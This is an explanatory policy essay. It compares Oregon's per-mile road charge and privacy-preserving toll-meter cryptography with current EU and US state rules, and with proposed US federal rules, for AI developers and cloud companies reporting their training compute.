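The order reflects what is easiest to administer. The Oregon Department of Transportation starts with cars already on the road because it deals with their owners at registration, and renewals are spread over time, so the programme can grow gradually. Dealers get six more months to learn how to enrol buyers. Plug-in hybrids come last because the department still has to work out how to credit their owners for fuel tax.

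Electric car owners in Oregon can choose between a meter and a flat fee of $340 a year. Their choices will be the first evidence from the state on how people who did not volunteer prefer to report their mileage. However, electric car owners are not typical drivers, and some will choose the flat fee only to save money.

The same law raised other taxes, and Republicans gathered enough signatures to put those increases to a statewide vote. Measure 120 covered a 6-cent rise in the fuel tax, higher title and registration fees and a temporary payroll tax. Dole (2026) reports in *Gas tax failure* that more than 83% of voters rejected it on 19 May 2026. The mileage charge was not on the ballot and will go ahead on schedule, according to ODOT's *House Bill 3991*.

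When voters angry about petrol prices rejected the fuel tax increase, they also kept the mileage rate down for electric car owners. The law sets that rate at 5% of the fuel tax, so a tax of 46 cents would have meant 2.3 cents a mile. With the tax still at 40 cents, electric car owners will pay 2 cents. The flat fee did not change, so it now equals the mileage charge at 17,000 miles a year instead of about 14,800.

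In April 2026, before the vote, the department forecast that its highway fund would grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, and that the new mileage charge would account for all of the growth.

### Objections to tracking and objections to paying

People may oppose a mileage charge because they object to being tracked, to the amount they would pay, or to how the charge falls on different people. The Oregon referendum helps distinguish these reasons because a state can collect fuel tax without tracking drivers. In the Portland area, where voters usually support tax measures, 75% voted no. More than 90% did in most Eastern Oregon counties, and nearly 97% in Harney County. Dole attributes the result to the cost of living and to petrol prices, which the war in Iran had pushed up by 40% or more.

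Oregonians passed every local measure to fund roads on the same day they rejected the gas tax, according to Bartholomew and Miller (2026), in *Despite hearty rejection of gas tax, Oregonians are far from sour on all taxes*. In November, however, about 70% of voters in the eastern city of La Grande turned down a local fuel tax of 5 cents a gallon, as OPB's *La Grande’s gas tax defeat echoes Oregon’s rejection of state transportation funding* (2026) reports. A road tax can therefore lose badly when privacy is not at stake, so a mileage charge could meet the same resistance even if its meter revealed nothing.

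Opponents left the mileage charge out of their petition, so the vote does not show support for it. One likely reason they left it out is that it will apply only to electric and hybrid cars, so most drivers have no bill to protest yet. Streetsblog USA's *The End of Gas Pain?* describes public acceptance as unclear and reports that many drivers understand only the basics of how fuel taxes work. ODOT hopes that ten years without a reported data breach will reassure drivers.

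Survey evidence also suggests that people objected mainly to the cost. In a 2016 survey that Jones and Bock describe, Oregonians liked a mileage charge about as much as higher registration fees, a higher fuel tax or a sales tax on vehicles. If tracking had been a decisive objection, the mileage charge should have been less popular than the others. However, a majority also thought that charging by the mile was fairer than the alternatives, which may have offset even a strong dislike of the meter.

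According to Jones and Bock, the public's main concern by 2017 was unfairness to rural drivers, whereas ten years earlier it had been GPS. The option to report mileage without GPS may have made GPS less of a concern. Jones and Bock call the rural complaint inaccurate, citing an Oregon State University study of driving patterns. Rural drivers tend to own less efficient vehicles, so they already pay more fuel tax per mile, and most would pay about the same under a mileage charge. Richer households would pay more than poorer ones because they drive much more.

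At the rates of the time, a 15-mpg pickup driven 20,000 miles a year cost its owner $400 in fuel tax and would have cost $300 by the mile. A 40-mpg hybrid driven 8,000 miles would have gone from $60 to $120. These results assume that the per-mile charge replaces the fuel tax for everyone. The 2025 law charges only electric and hybrid cars, so the rural pickup owner gets no reduction, while a rural owner of an electric car pays more than an urban one who drives less. The flat fee limits the difference, since nobody has to pay more than $340.

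In Britain, a petition against road pricing on the prime minister's website collected about 1.8 million signatures in early 2007. It condemned tracking every vehicle, argued that fuel duty already made people pay more the more they drove, and called the charge unfair to the poor. Signatories had to endorse all three complaints, so we can't tell from the total which one moved them. The British charge planned for 2028 would use odometers, which addresses the complaint about tracking but not the other two.

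The Dutch government went further than Britain and drew up a law to put a GPS meter in every car. Drivers would have paid by the kilometre instead of paying taxes on buying and owning a car. The plan was contentious, but it failed after the governing coalition collapsed in February 2010 in a dispute over troops in Afghanistan. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that fear of tracking can defeat a mileage charge.

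American states are still running trials, and Michigan has a pay-per-mile pilot coming, according to Ziegler (2026), in *What to know about Michigan’s upcoming pay-per-mile pilot program*. A pilot could separate objections to location tracking from other objections by running an experiment on a random sample of drivers. Researchers would describe a charge based on odometer readings to half the drivers and a GPS-based charge at the same price to the other half. The difference in support between the groups would measure the objection to location tracking, and opposition to the odometer version would measure nearly all the other objections.

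Lorry operators have reacted differently from private motorists. Several European countries use GPS to help charge lorries by distance, and the National Academies found that privacy had not become a significant concern, partly because the industry was already used to closer regulation. The dispute was about cost, and governments offered concessions in return. Switzerland let lorries carry heavier loads across the Alps. Germany spent the revenue on motorways and set rates that let hauliers cut their charge by up to half by switching to the cleanest vehicles.

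### What a voluntary trial of compute reporting could find out

AI developers and cloud companies are more like hauliers than private motorists, and they may accept a meter if they get something in return. A voluntary trial among them could establish how much reporting costs, how much two methods of estimating FLOP disagree, and which figures companies consider trade secrets. Oregon's pilots were good at answering such practical questions. For example, they found that plug-in devices had trouble reading electric cars, the first cars the compulsory charge will cover.

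A voluntary trial could not establish how much large-scale training goes unreported, because companies with something to hide can stay out. Even a trial with high coverage could miss a large training run. Suppose developers with a combined 1.7 million H100-equivalent chips, roughly OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, reported on 98% of them. The other 2% would be 34,000 chips, enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

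But a compute regulator has an advantage over a road agency because it can list most of the companies that refuse to volunteer. Suppose two of 20 large developers are concealing a training run. If 14 of the 18 honest companies volunteer and neither of the other two does, the two concealing a run make up 33% of the six companies that remain, compared with 10% of the whole group. The regulator still does not know which two they are, but it has six companies to investigate instead of 20. Oregon could not narrow a search this way among the millions of drivers who ignored OReGO.

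This works only if most honest companies join. If 14 of the 18 honest companies stayed out to protect trade secrets, only two of the 16 refusers (12.5%) would be concealing a run, and refusal would be almost no evidence of concealment. A trial should therefore collect as little data as possible, ideally a usage total and no activity record, so that companies have fewer innocent reasons to decline. It should also record who declined, why, and roughly how many chips they control. OReGO counted its volunteers carefully but had no comparable record of the people who considered joining and declined.

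Offering companies a non-cash benefit for reporting would change who volunteers, as refunds did in Oregon. If reporting brought faster approval for new data centres, for example, companies would volunteer to get that approval as well as to show that they had nothing to hide. The group would be more varied, so its experience would better indicate how a compulsory rule would work. But some companies might misreport to get the benefit, so the regulator would have to check the figures independently.

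Everyday use of AI models raises a further problem of consent. Drivers who joined OReGO agreed to share their own mileage, but an AI company that joined a trial of usage reporting would share figures about its customers, who might never hear of the trial. The company's participation would not show that its customers were willing to take part. Totals for the whole service would reveal little about any one customer, but frequent totals for each account would reveal far more.

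## Toll meters that prove the bill without revealing the route

When a charge depends on where people drive, somebody has to match each trip to a price. Oregon's account managers do this from location data. A meter in the car could calculate the charge and send only the amount due, but the driver has physical access to the meter. She could switch it off, feed it false GPS signals, apply the wrong prices or change the total. An authority that saw only the total could not detect any of this.

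Cryptographers have designed meters that solve much of this problem. The driver is the prover, the party whose usage the meter measures. She sends her total with evidence that it is correct. The authority is the verifier, the party that checks the measurement. It can test the evidence without learning where she drove. Random roadside checks catch drivers who leave trips out.

### Commitments

A commitment is a cryptographic value that fixes a number without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. The prover can open it later to show the number. The verifier cannot read the number before then (the hiding property), and the prover cannot change it after handing over the commitment (the binding property).

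Balasch, Rial and colleagues (2010), in *PrETP*, the design of a toll meter built in Leuven, Belgium, calculate a commitment c like this:

c = g^x × h^r mod n

Here x is the number to hide, r is a new random number the prover picks each time, and g, h and n are public. "Mod n" means dividing by n and keeping the remainder.

The random number hides the price by making two commitments to the same price look unrelated. Without it, the verifier could calculate the commitment for every price on the official list and see which one matched. To open a commitment, the prover reveals x and r, and the verifier repeats the calculation. To cheat, the prover would need a different x and r that gave the same c. Nobody knows a practical way to find them when n has hundreds of digits and the prover does not know its factors.

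These commitments also have an additive property. Multiplying two of them adds the numbers inside:

(g^x₁ × h^r₁) × (g^x₂ × h^r₂) = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The result is a commitment to the sum of the two prices, and the sum of the two random numbers opens it. A verifier can therefore check the total of a list of prices without seeing any of them.

### How PrETP builds a bill

In PrETP, a public authority levies the toll and photographs cars at the roadside, while a toll company supplies the meters and handles the bills. If the toll per kilometre is 5p on a motorway at rush hour, 3p on a main road and 2p on a side street, a driver who covers one kilometre of each owes 10p.

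As she drives, the meter splits her route into one-kilometre segments and looks up the price of each. It then produces three items per segment:

- A fingerprint of the place and time. The meter makes it with a hash function, which turns data into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. It mixes in a random number so that the company cannot find the segment by trying every road and minute in turn.
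- A commitment to the price.
- A proof that the price is on the official list.

The table shows a small example of the price commitments, with g = 4, h = 9 and n = 143. The last row shows what the meter should get by adding up the prices and the random numbers.

| Segment | Price x | Random number r | 4^x × 9^r mod 143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5 | 4 | 38 |
| Main road | 3 | 7 | 69 |
| Side street | 2 | 6 | 133 |
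| Total | 10 | 17 | 92 |

At the end of the month, the meter signs and sends the total price (10), the total of the random numbers (17) and the three items for each segment. The company multiplies the commitments (38 × 69 × 133 = 348,726) and divides by 143, which leaves a remainder of 92. It then calculates 4^10 × 9^17 mod 143 and also gets 92. The hidden prices therefore add up to 10p, and the company has not seen the individual prices of 5p, 3p and 2p. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the prices by trial and error. Balasch and colleagues tested values of n with about 300 to 600 digits.

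Suppose a camera photographed her number plate on the main road at 8.10 one morning. The authority signs a record of the observation, and the company forwards it to the meter. The meter finds the matching segment and sends back its place and time, its price of 3p and the random number 7, while the motorway and the side street stay sealed. The company checks that the place and time match both the photograph and the fingerprint, that 4^3 × 9^7 mod 143 is 69, and that 3p was the right price for that road at that hour.

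If she had switched the meter off on the main road, she would have no segment to open. She could not add one afterwards, because the meter had already signed and sent the bill. The signature also prevents the company from altering her commitments and then accusing her of fraud.

An earlier design by de Jonge and Jacobs used hashes for the prices as well. Balasch and colleagues explain that because hashes can't be added together, a driver who was checked also had to reveal her subtotals for that day, week and month. The additive property removes the need for those subtotals.

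### Why every price needs a proof

The multiplication shows only that the hidden numbers add up to the total. A driver could invent a fourth segment, in a place she never visited, and commit to a price of −8p. Her bill would fall from 10p to 2p, and the company's check would still succeed. A photograph would almost never expose her, because she has to open only the segment where a camera photographed her car, and no camera could have photographed it in a place she never visited.

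PrETP prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company signs every price on its list in advance. For each segment, the meter proves that it holds the company's signature on the price inside the commitment, without revealing the price. The company never signed −8p, so the meter cannot produce a proof for it.

A driver could still commit to 2p for a motorway segment that costs 5p, since both prices are on the list, but she would save only 3p. To save much money she would have to cheat on many segments, and random photographs are good at catching that.

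The proofs account for most of the meter's cryptographic work. The Leuven prototype used $500 of off-the-shelf parts and a 72 MHz processor. It could keep up with a car travelling at up to 57 km/h with a 2,048-bit n, or 350 km/h with a 1,024-bit n, but keys of 1,024 bits are no longer considered safe. Modern phone processors are so much faster that processing speed should not be an obstacle. The company's computer took 88 seconds to check one car's monthly driving at the higher security level, so 36 such machines could serve a million cars. At the lower security level, each car's monthly data came to about 2 megabytes, roughly the size of the raw GPS trace.

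The price list is a more lasting constraint. It has to be short because the meter stores a signature for every price, and the prototype's list had only nine prices. The price of a segment must also depend on that segment alone. With its one-kilometre segments, PrETP could not apply the surcharge Oregon tested for short trips on main roads, because the price of each kilometre would depend on the rest of the trip.

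### Unnamed records on a server

A year before PrETP, Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg (2009) proposed a different system, *VPriv*, in which the meter sends location records to a server without the driver's name.

When a driver registers, her software generates a list of random tags and gives the server commitments to them. As she drives, the car uploads points, each with a tag, a time and a place. It changes the tag about once a minute, using some 2,000 tags a month. The server collects points from all drivers but cannot tell whose they are, as long as the cars upload them through a network that hides the sender.

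At the end of the month, the server prices each point. The driver's software downloads about 10,000 priced points, hers and many other people's, and adds up the prices of her own. It then has to prove, in a series of rounds, that the total is right without revealing which points are hers.

In each round, the software shuffles the downloaded list, encrypts the tags with a secret key and commits to the prices. The server then chooses one of two tests at random:

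- The software reveals the key, and the server checks that it encrypted the list honestly.
- The software reveals its own tags in encrypted form. The server finds them in the encrypted list, multiplies the matching price commitments and checks the total.

The server gets the result of only one test per round, because the two results together would identify the driver's tags. The software then uses a new key for the next round. A driver who reports a false total must fail at least one of the tests, so her chance of passing each round is at most one in two. Her chance of passing ten rounds is at most (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

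Ten rounds took about 100 seconds per car. The server's work took about 50 seconds, plus 4 seconds to send the data. At 54 seconds per car, one processor core can handle 48,000 cars in a 30-day month, so a million cars would need 21 cores, which Popa and colleagues rounded up to 30. Fairplay, a general-purpose tool for computing on secret data, ran out of memory at 75 tags when they tried a simplified version of the same task.

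The researchers also had a year of GPS traces from 27 taxis, mostly around Boston. They used these only to estimate how often police cars at the roadside would see a vehicle, not to test the cryptography. In a simulation that placed police cars at random among the 300 or so busiest stretches of road, 20 police cars were enough to see about 90% of 4,826 one-day journeys. However, the taxis were on the road for many hours a day, and a private car that makes two short trips would be much easier to miss.

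### How many checks catch a cheat

Both designs rely on roadside checks to catch drivers who leave out part of their route. Call the share of segments that a driver leaves out q, and the number of times a camera photographs her at random n. Each photograph has a chance q of landing on a segment she left out and a chance 1 − q of landing on one she reported. She escapes only if all n photographs land on reported segments, which has a probability of (1 − q)^n. The chance of catching her is therefore:

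P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If she leaves out 10% of her segments, 22 photographs give a chance of 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. Smaller omissions take many more:

| Share of segments left out | Photographs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

Here n is the number of photographs taken of one driver, not the number of cameras. For someone who drives 1,500 km a month, 22 photographs would reveal about 1.5% of her one-kilometre segments. A GPS trace would reveal far more, but each photograph still shows where she was on a particular date.

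The longer a driver cheats, the more likely the authority is to catch her. Popa and colleagues use the same formula with time in place of segments, and consider a 1 in 500 chance of a check in each minute of driving. They put average American driving at about 28 hours a month. If a driver keeps her meter off a tenth of the time, the chance of a check that she cannot answer is 1 in 5,000 per minute. The authority then has a 29% chance of catching her in a month and a 98% chance over a year, during which cameras would photograph her about 40 times. If she saves £3 a month by cheating, even a fine of £11 would make her lose money on average.

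These figures assume that the photographs are a random sample of her driving. If she switches the meter off only on back lanes that never have cameras, the formula greatly overstates her risk of being caught. Random sampling matters in the same way whenever a verifier checks a sample of records that someone else keeps, including in proposals to check the training records of AI developers.

### What the checks reveal

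A spot check reveals where a driver was. Under PrETP, the authority already has the photograph when it asks for the matching segment, so opening the segment reveals only the rest of that kilometre and its price. But the photographs accumulate, and Fetzer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *P4TC* that the number of checks is a trade-off between honesty and privacy. Balasch and colleagues argue that European data protection law would allow the authority to keep data from these checks only when it finds an infringement. This protection depends on the law, because the cryptography cannot make anyone delete a photograph or stop the police from using the same cameras for another purpose.

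Better roadside equipment could avoid recording honest drivers at all. *SPEcTRe* (Day, Huang and colleagues, 2011) proposes that each car broadcast electronic tokens that a server has signed without seeing them. At the end of the month, the driver returns the unused tokens and pays for the used ones. (Anonymous prepaid credits for AI models would use the same kind of token.) A roadside checker tests each token as the car passes and takes action only against cars without a valid one, so it has to work out which car sent which token, perhaps with directional antennas. It also has to stay connected to a central server in case two drivers use the same token at once.

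An authority could also abuse its power to question drivers about sightings. Hoepman and Huitema, in *Privacy Enhanced Fraud Resistant Road Pricing*, object that in both VPriv and PrETP the driver cannot tell whether a request is based on a real sighting. An official who wanted to know whether she had visited a certain clinic could claim that a camera saw her car outside. If she had been there, her meter would open the segment and confirm it. PrETP requires the authority to sign every request, which stops the toll company from inventing sightings but doesn't stop the authority, which Balasch and colleagues assume is honest.

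Hoepman and Huitema would avoid questioning drivers by dividing the work among several organisations. One company prices short stretches of route without knowing which car or trip they belong to. Another adds up the prices for each trip without seeing any locations. A billing office learns only the total for each car. When a reported location matches a spot check, the pricing company issues a token that is sent with the bill, and the billing office compares the tokens with its list of cars photographed in spot checks. The driver's privacy now depends on these organisations not pooling their data.

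A request in PrETP shows the driver where a camera was. According to Fetzer and colleagues, *The Phantom Tollbooth* (Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues, 2011) identified the danger that drivers would share these locations and report honestly only near the cameras. A check that drivers can predict no longer counts towards n in the formula.

Their answer was a system called Milo, which lets the authority check a segment without showing the driver which one it checked. But Fetzer and colleagues note that a driver whom Milo catches cheating still learns where the camera was, so dishonest drivers can keep warning each other.

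The authority could instead wait for everyone's bill before asking any questions. In *Cell-based Roadpricing*, Garcia, Verheul and Jacobs see two problems with this. Some drivers will be abroad when the bills are due and could adjust theirs later, once the locations are known. Others could answer a request by claiming their meter is broken or stolen.

Garcia and colleagues prefer to divide the map into small cells and put a tamper-resistant chip in the meter. The chip holds a secret list of the cells with cameras and issues an encrypted ticket whenever the car enters a cell. The ticket contains useful evidence only if the cell is on the list. The driver cannot tell the tickets apart, so she does not know when it is safe to cheat. Garcia and colleagues call the chip the authority's ambassador, or "spy, if you like". This design protects the camera locations well until somebody breaks into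 a chip, and then the system fails.

### What the records and the total reveal

Location records can identify a driver even with names removed. If only one car uses a country road at three in the morning, anyone with VPriv's database can link its points and follow it home. Popa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting points only where traffic is heavy. That may suit a congestion charge, but a per-mile charge would miss driving on quiet country roads. PrETP avoids the problem by keeping the points in the car.

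The bill can reveal a route even when the route itself is perfectly protected. If three toll points charge $2.30, $3.10 and $5.20, a monthly bill of $5.40 can only mean one visit to each of the first two. Popa and colleagues were somewhat reassured that working back from a total to its parts is, in general, a very hard computing problem. But a real toll network may have so few prices that a computer can list every combination.

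In *Why Privacy-Preserving Protocols Are Sometimes Not Enough*, Adavoudi Jolfaei, Rupp and colleagues tried this with Brisbane's toll prices and road map. Using only information that a driver's bank would already have, they listed every set of visits that fitted a monthly total and picked one at random. For bills of up to 10 Australian dollars, which covered about 61% of drivers, the method could identify the toll points and the number of visits with up to 94% success.

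In a follow-up study, *Differential Privacy to the Rescue?*, Adavoudi Jolfaei, Engel and colleagues tested a remedy. The driver's software sometimes replaces the true bill with another plausible amount, using random numbers. The driver and the toll operator generate these numbers together so that the driver cannot simply choose a low bill. This made the attack much less successful, but some drivers would pay more than they owed.

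A flat rate per mile is a simpler remedy, because the total then reveals only the distance driven. The more finely a government varies its prices by place and time, the more the total can reveal about the route. PrETP also reveals the number of segments, and so the distance, unless the meter adds dummy segments priced at zero.

### Charging at the gantry

PrETP and VPriv are for GPS meters. Most electronic tolling uses short-range radio between a device in the car and a roadside unit, often on a gantry. P4TC applies commitments to this set-up and needs no random spot checks.

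The device holds a wallet, which is a commitment to the amount the driver owes so far. At each gantry, the device makes a new commitment to the same balance, using a new random number so that nobody can connect it to the last one. The device then proves in zero knowledge that the toll system has signed an earlier commitment to this balance. The gantry uses the commitment's additive property to add the toll without learning the balance, and signs the result. At the end of the month, the driver reveals the final balance and pays it.

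A dishonest driver might restore an old copy of her wallet from before she ran up the debt. The designers deter this with some school geometry. Each version of the wallet contains a straight line whose slope is the driver's secret key. When she uses that version, the gantry picks a random number u and the device must return the height of the line at that point:

t = (secret key) × u + (random offset)

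Suppose a driver's key is 7 and her wallet's offset is 3. If a gantry picks 2, it receives 7 × 2 + 3 = 17. Many lines pass through that one point, so the toll company can't work out the slope, which is her key. But if she reuses the same version of her wallet at another gantry, which picks 5, the device returns 7 × 5 + 3 = 38. The company can then calculate the slope, (38 − 17) / (5 − 2) = 7, and identify her. An honest driver's wallet gets a new offset each time, so each of her points lies on a different line.

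Cameras photograph cars only when a device fails to respond or something else goes wrong. A photograph may include innocent drivers in neighbouring lanes, who can then prove that they paid. The exchange with the gantry takes about 0.8 seconds of computing, and a car at 120 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to cross a 50-metre toll zone, so drivers would not have to slow down.

P4TC also handles broken devices, a practical problem that many earlier designs ignored. If a device breaks, the toll company has no record from which to calculate the bill. Each driver therefore deposits an encrypted key that only a trusted third party, the dispute resolver, can unlock. With the resolver's help, the company can link that driver's trips and recalculate what she owes. Fetzer and colleagues suggest a privacy organisation for the role. They also mention that a court might order the resolver to help the police, so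 a driver's anonymity depends on the resolver protecting it.

The larger limitation is that P4TC needs a roadside unit at every charging point. That is reasonable for bridges and motorways, since toll roads already have these units, but a state that wanted to charge for every mile could not put one on every road.

### Why road agencies have not adopted it

No road agency appears to use any of these systems. Fetzer and colleagues write that the toll systems in use identify drivers to bill them, and Adavoudi Jolfaei and colleagues report that operators generally store the time and place of each visit. Neither paper fully explains why agencies have kept these methods, but several reasons seem likely.

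Most governments that charge by the mile have not needed cryptography. Britain, New Zealand, Iceland and Hawaii can get a total from the odometer. A commitment scheme is useful only when the price depends on place or time, and few governments have charged private cars that way. The Netherlands planned to, and its proposal prompted Hoepman and Huitema to design their system. But the Dutch plan collapsed in 2010, the year PrETP was published, so these systems lost their most obvious customer.

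Where a programme uses location data, legal rules are easier to introduce than new meters. Oregon's 30-day deletion rule needed no new roadside equipment, whereas PrETP would have required cameras in unpredictable places and staff to pursue drivers whose meters did not respond. Fetzer and colleagues argue that toll companies would save money by not having to protect sensitive data or pay for breaches. Companies with working billing systems evidently do not think those savings are enough reason to replace them.

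Customers have not pressed for it either. Highway 407 in Ontario, which opened in 1997 as the first road with only electronic tolls, let drivers open anonymous accounts. Few had done so by 2005, according to Streetsblog USA's *Getting Over the Privacy Hurdle to Mileage Based Road Fees* (2012). But anonymous account holders had to pay in cash, so the low uptake may show only that people dislike inconvenience, and it is little guide to how they would react to a private meter that took no extra effort.

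Such a meter might not reassure drivers, just as the zone totals in Oregon's first pilot did not. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the authority that the driver is honest, but the driver still has to trust the meter. A dishonest manufacturer could hide her location in the "random" numbers that the meter sends, a risk that Balasch and colleagues acknowledge. An agency would therefore need independent laboratories to inspect the meters and every later software update.

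## What governments ask AI developers and cloud companies to report

A regulator can check a compute total only if somebody has to report one, and few AI laws yet require that. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to send a FLOP figure for their largest models. California, New York and Illinois use compute only to decide which developers their laws cover, and they ask those developers for other information. None of these laws requires compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to report on their customers, though the US government proposed a rule in 2024 that would.

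### The European notification

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 52*, allows two weeks. That would be slow if the two weeks ran only from the moment the model passed the threshold. The 30,000 H100 chips in the earlier example do about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so they would reach the threshold in under ten days and be close to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP two weeks after that.

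Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Developers have to reserve compute well in advance, so they should know roughly how much they will use. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking its actual use. Any later training by the developer counts towards the same total.

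The notification must include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. Because the Commission accepts an error of 30%, the actual compute behind a reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. If the developer used the formula C = 6ND and showed its working, the description would also disclose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), which many companies keep secret.

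An estimate of compute made before training is a forecast, like the mileage estimate British drivers will give for the year ahead. An odometer will later correct the driver's figure, but AI developers have no comparable sealed instrument. The closest thing is the technical documentation they must keep up to date and hand over on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers a model's design, training process and data, and the computing resources and energy used. Developers also produce these records themselves, but a false compute total is harder to maintain when it has to agree with the energy figure.

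A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission then strongly advises it to send any information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as test results, the number of parameters, training techniques and how it selected its data. The developer must comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers its case. Drivers in Oregon make a similar choice when they share location data to avoid paying for miles driven in Washington. In both cases, a total is enough to apply the basic charge or duty, but an exemption requires a record of activity.

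The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, meaning risks that could spread widely across the EU. The Act protects trade secrets in that list and does not require it to include compute figures. A developer that fails to notify the Commission can be fined, and the Commission can classify the model this way without a notification.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to a model to test it and, in serious cases, asking a developer to withdraw it. The office prefers to begin with informal technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's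 first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The European system therefore starts with a short report and lets officials ask for much more when they have questions.

### State laws that use a threshold but collect no total

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Each covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers and have extra duties.

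| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
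| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

None of the three laws requires a developer to say how much compute it used. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that releases a new model must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An outsider could not work out from these documents whether the model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP or 2 × 10^27.

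The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. One covers critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that its developer could no longer control. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The other, normally sent every three months, summarizes any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These reports might be the only way the state learns about a model that a company trains but never releases.

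California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and it limits access to the summaries to officials who need to see them. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not restrict how an agency that receives a report may use it, whereas Oregon's mileage law limits who may receive a driver's data.

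The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a register in which large developers must file their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. This information identifies companies and is far less sensitive than a list of private customers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able to make developers report their total compute in FLOP without another vote in the legislature.

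Illinois requires almost the same register and publishes the names of the companies on it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read sensitive documents on site and can restrict what it copies. The state receives a redacted report. Like an account manager in Oregon, the auditor sees the detailed records and passes on only part of what it learns.

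The audit checks whether a large developer has followed the law's safety and transparency rules. It would not catch a company that understated its compute, considered itself exempt, and so never hired an auditor. Each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and the state receives no figure to check. California's legislature seems to have noticed this weakness, since it told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for ones that someone other than the developer can verify.

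Another gap is that the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue could use investors' money to pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $139 million at the rental price assumed earlier. It would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not face those penalties if it failed to. Even for large developers, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

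### The revoked order and the 2024 cloud rule

The states borrowed their threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure matches the one in the order. The order required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

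The reporting threshold for clusters was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, about that of 100,000 H100s. An owner could comply without saying whether the chips had spent the year training one model, answering requests or sitting idle.

The order also led the Commerce Department to propose a rule for cloud companies in January 2024. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep a file on each one, containing:

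- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, that the customer used to reach or manage the account.

Most of this is ordinary identity data that a company needs for billing. IP addresses are more revealing, because each one gives a rough location. A single IP address recorded when the customer opens an account mainly helps confirm who they are, but a dated list of every address used since then is a record of activity that could show when an employee travelled abroad.

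Cloud companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included an estimate of the operations used and the expected dates of the training run. But a provider can't tell from the amount of compute whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network. To judge that, it would have to look at the customer's data and code, test the finished model or rely on the customer's own description. The rule could therefore have pushed cloud companies beyond checking billing records and into inspecting their customers' work.

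The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule's identity checks were also based on an order from January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

### Know-your-customer checks for large users

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to verify who its customers are and keep records of them. Banks have long done this to detect money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed applying KYC rules to companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

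Egan and Heim were responding to a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this remote use. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because American cloud companies would lose business and China would be encouraged to build its own supply. They also argued that renting gives a government more control than selling, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time but a seller cannot recall a chip it has shipped. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a different bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled chips under export controls. That bill covers who may use the chips and would not by itself produce a compute total.

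Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government and industry would agree on a compute threshold and update it as training methods improve. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud and keep records. They would also report customers that matched "high-risk" profiles set by the government. The government could order providers to refuse service to these customers.

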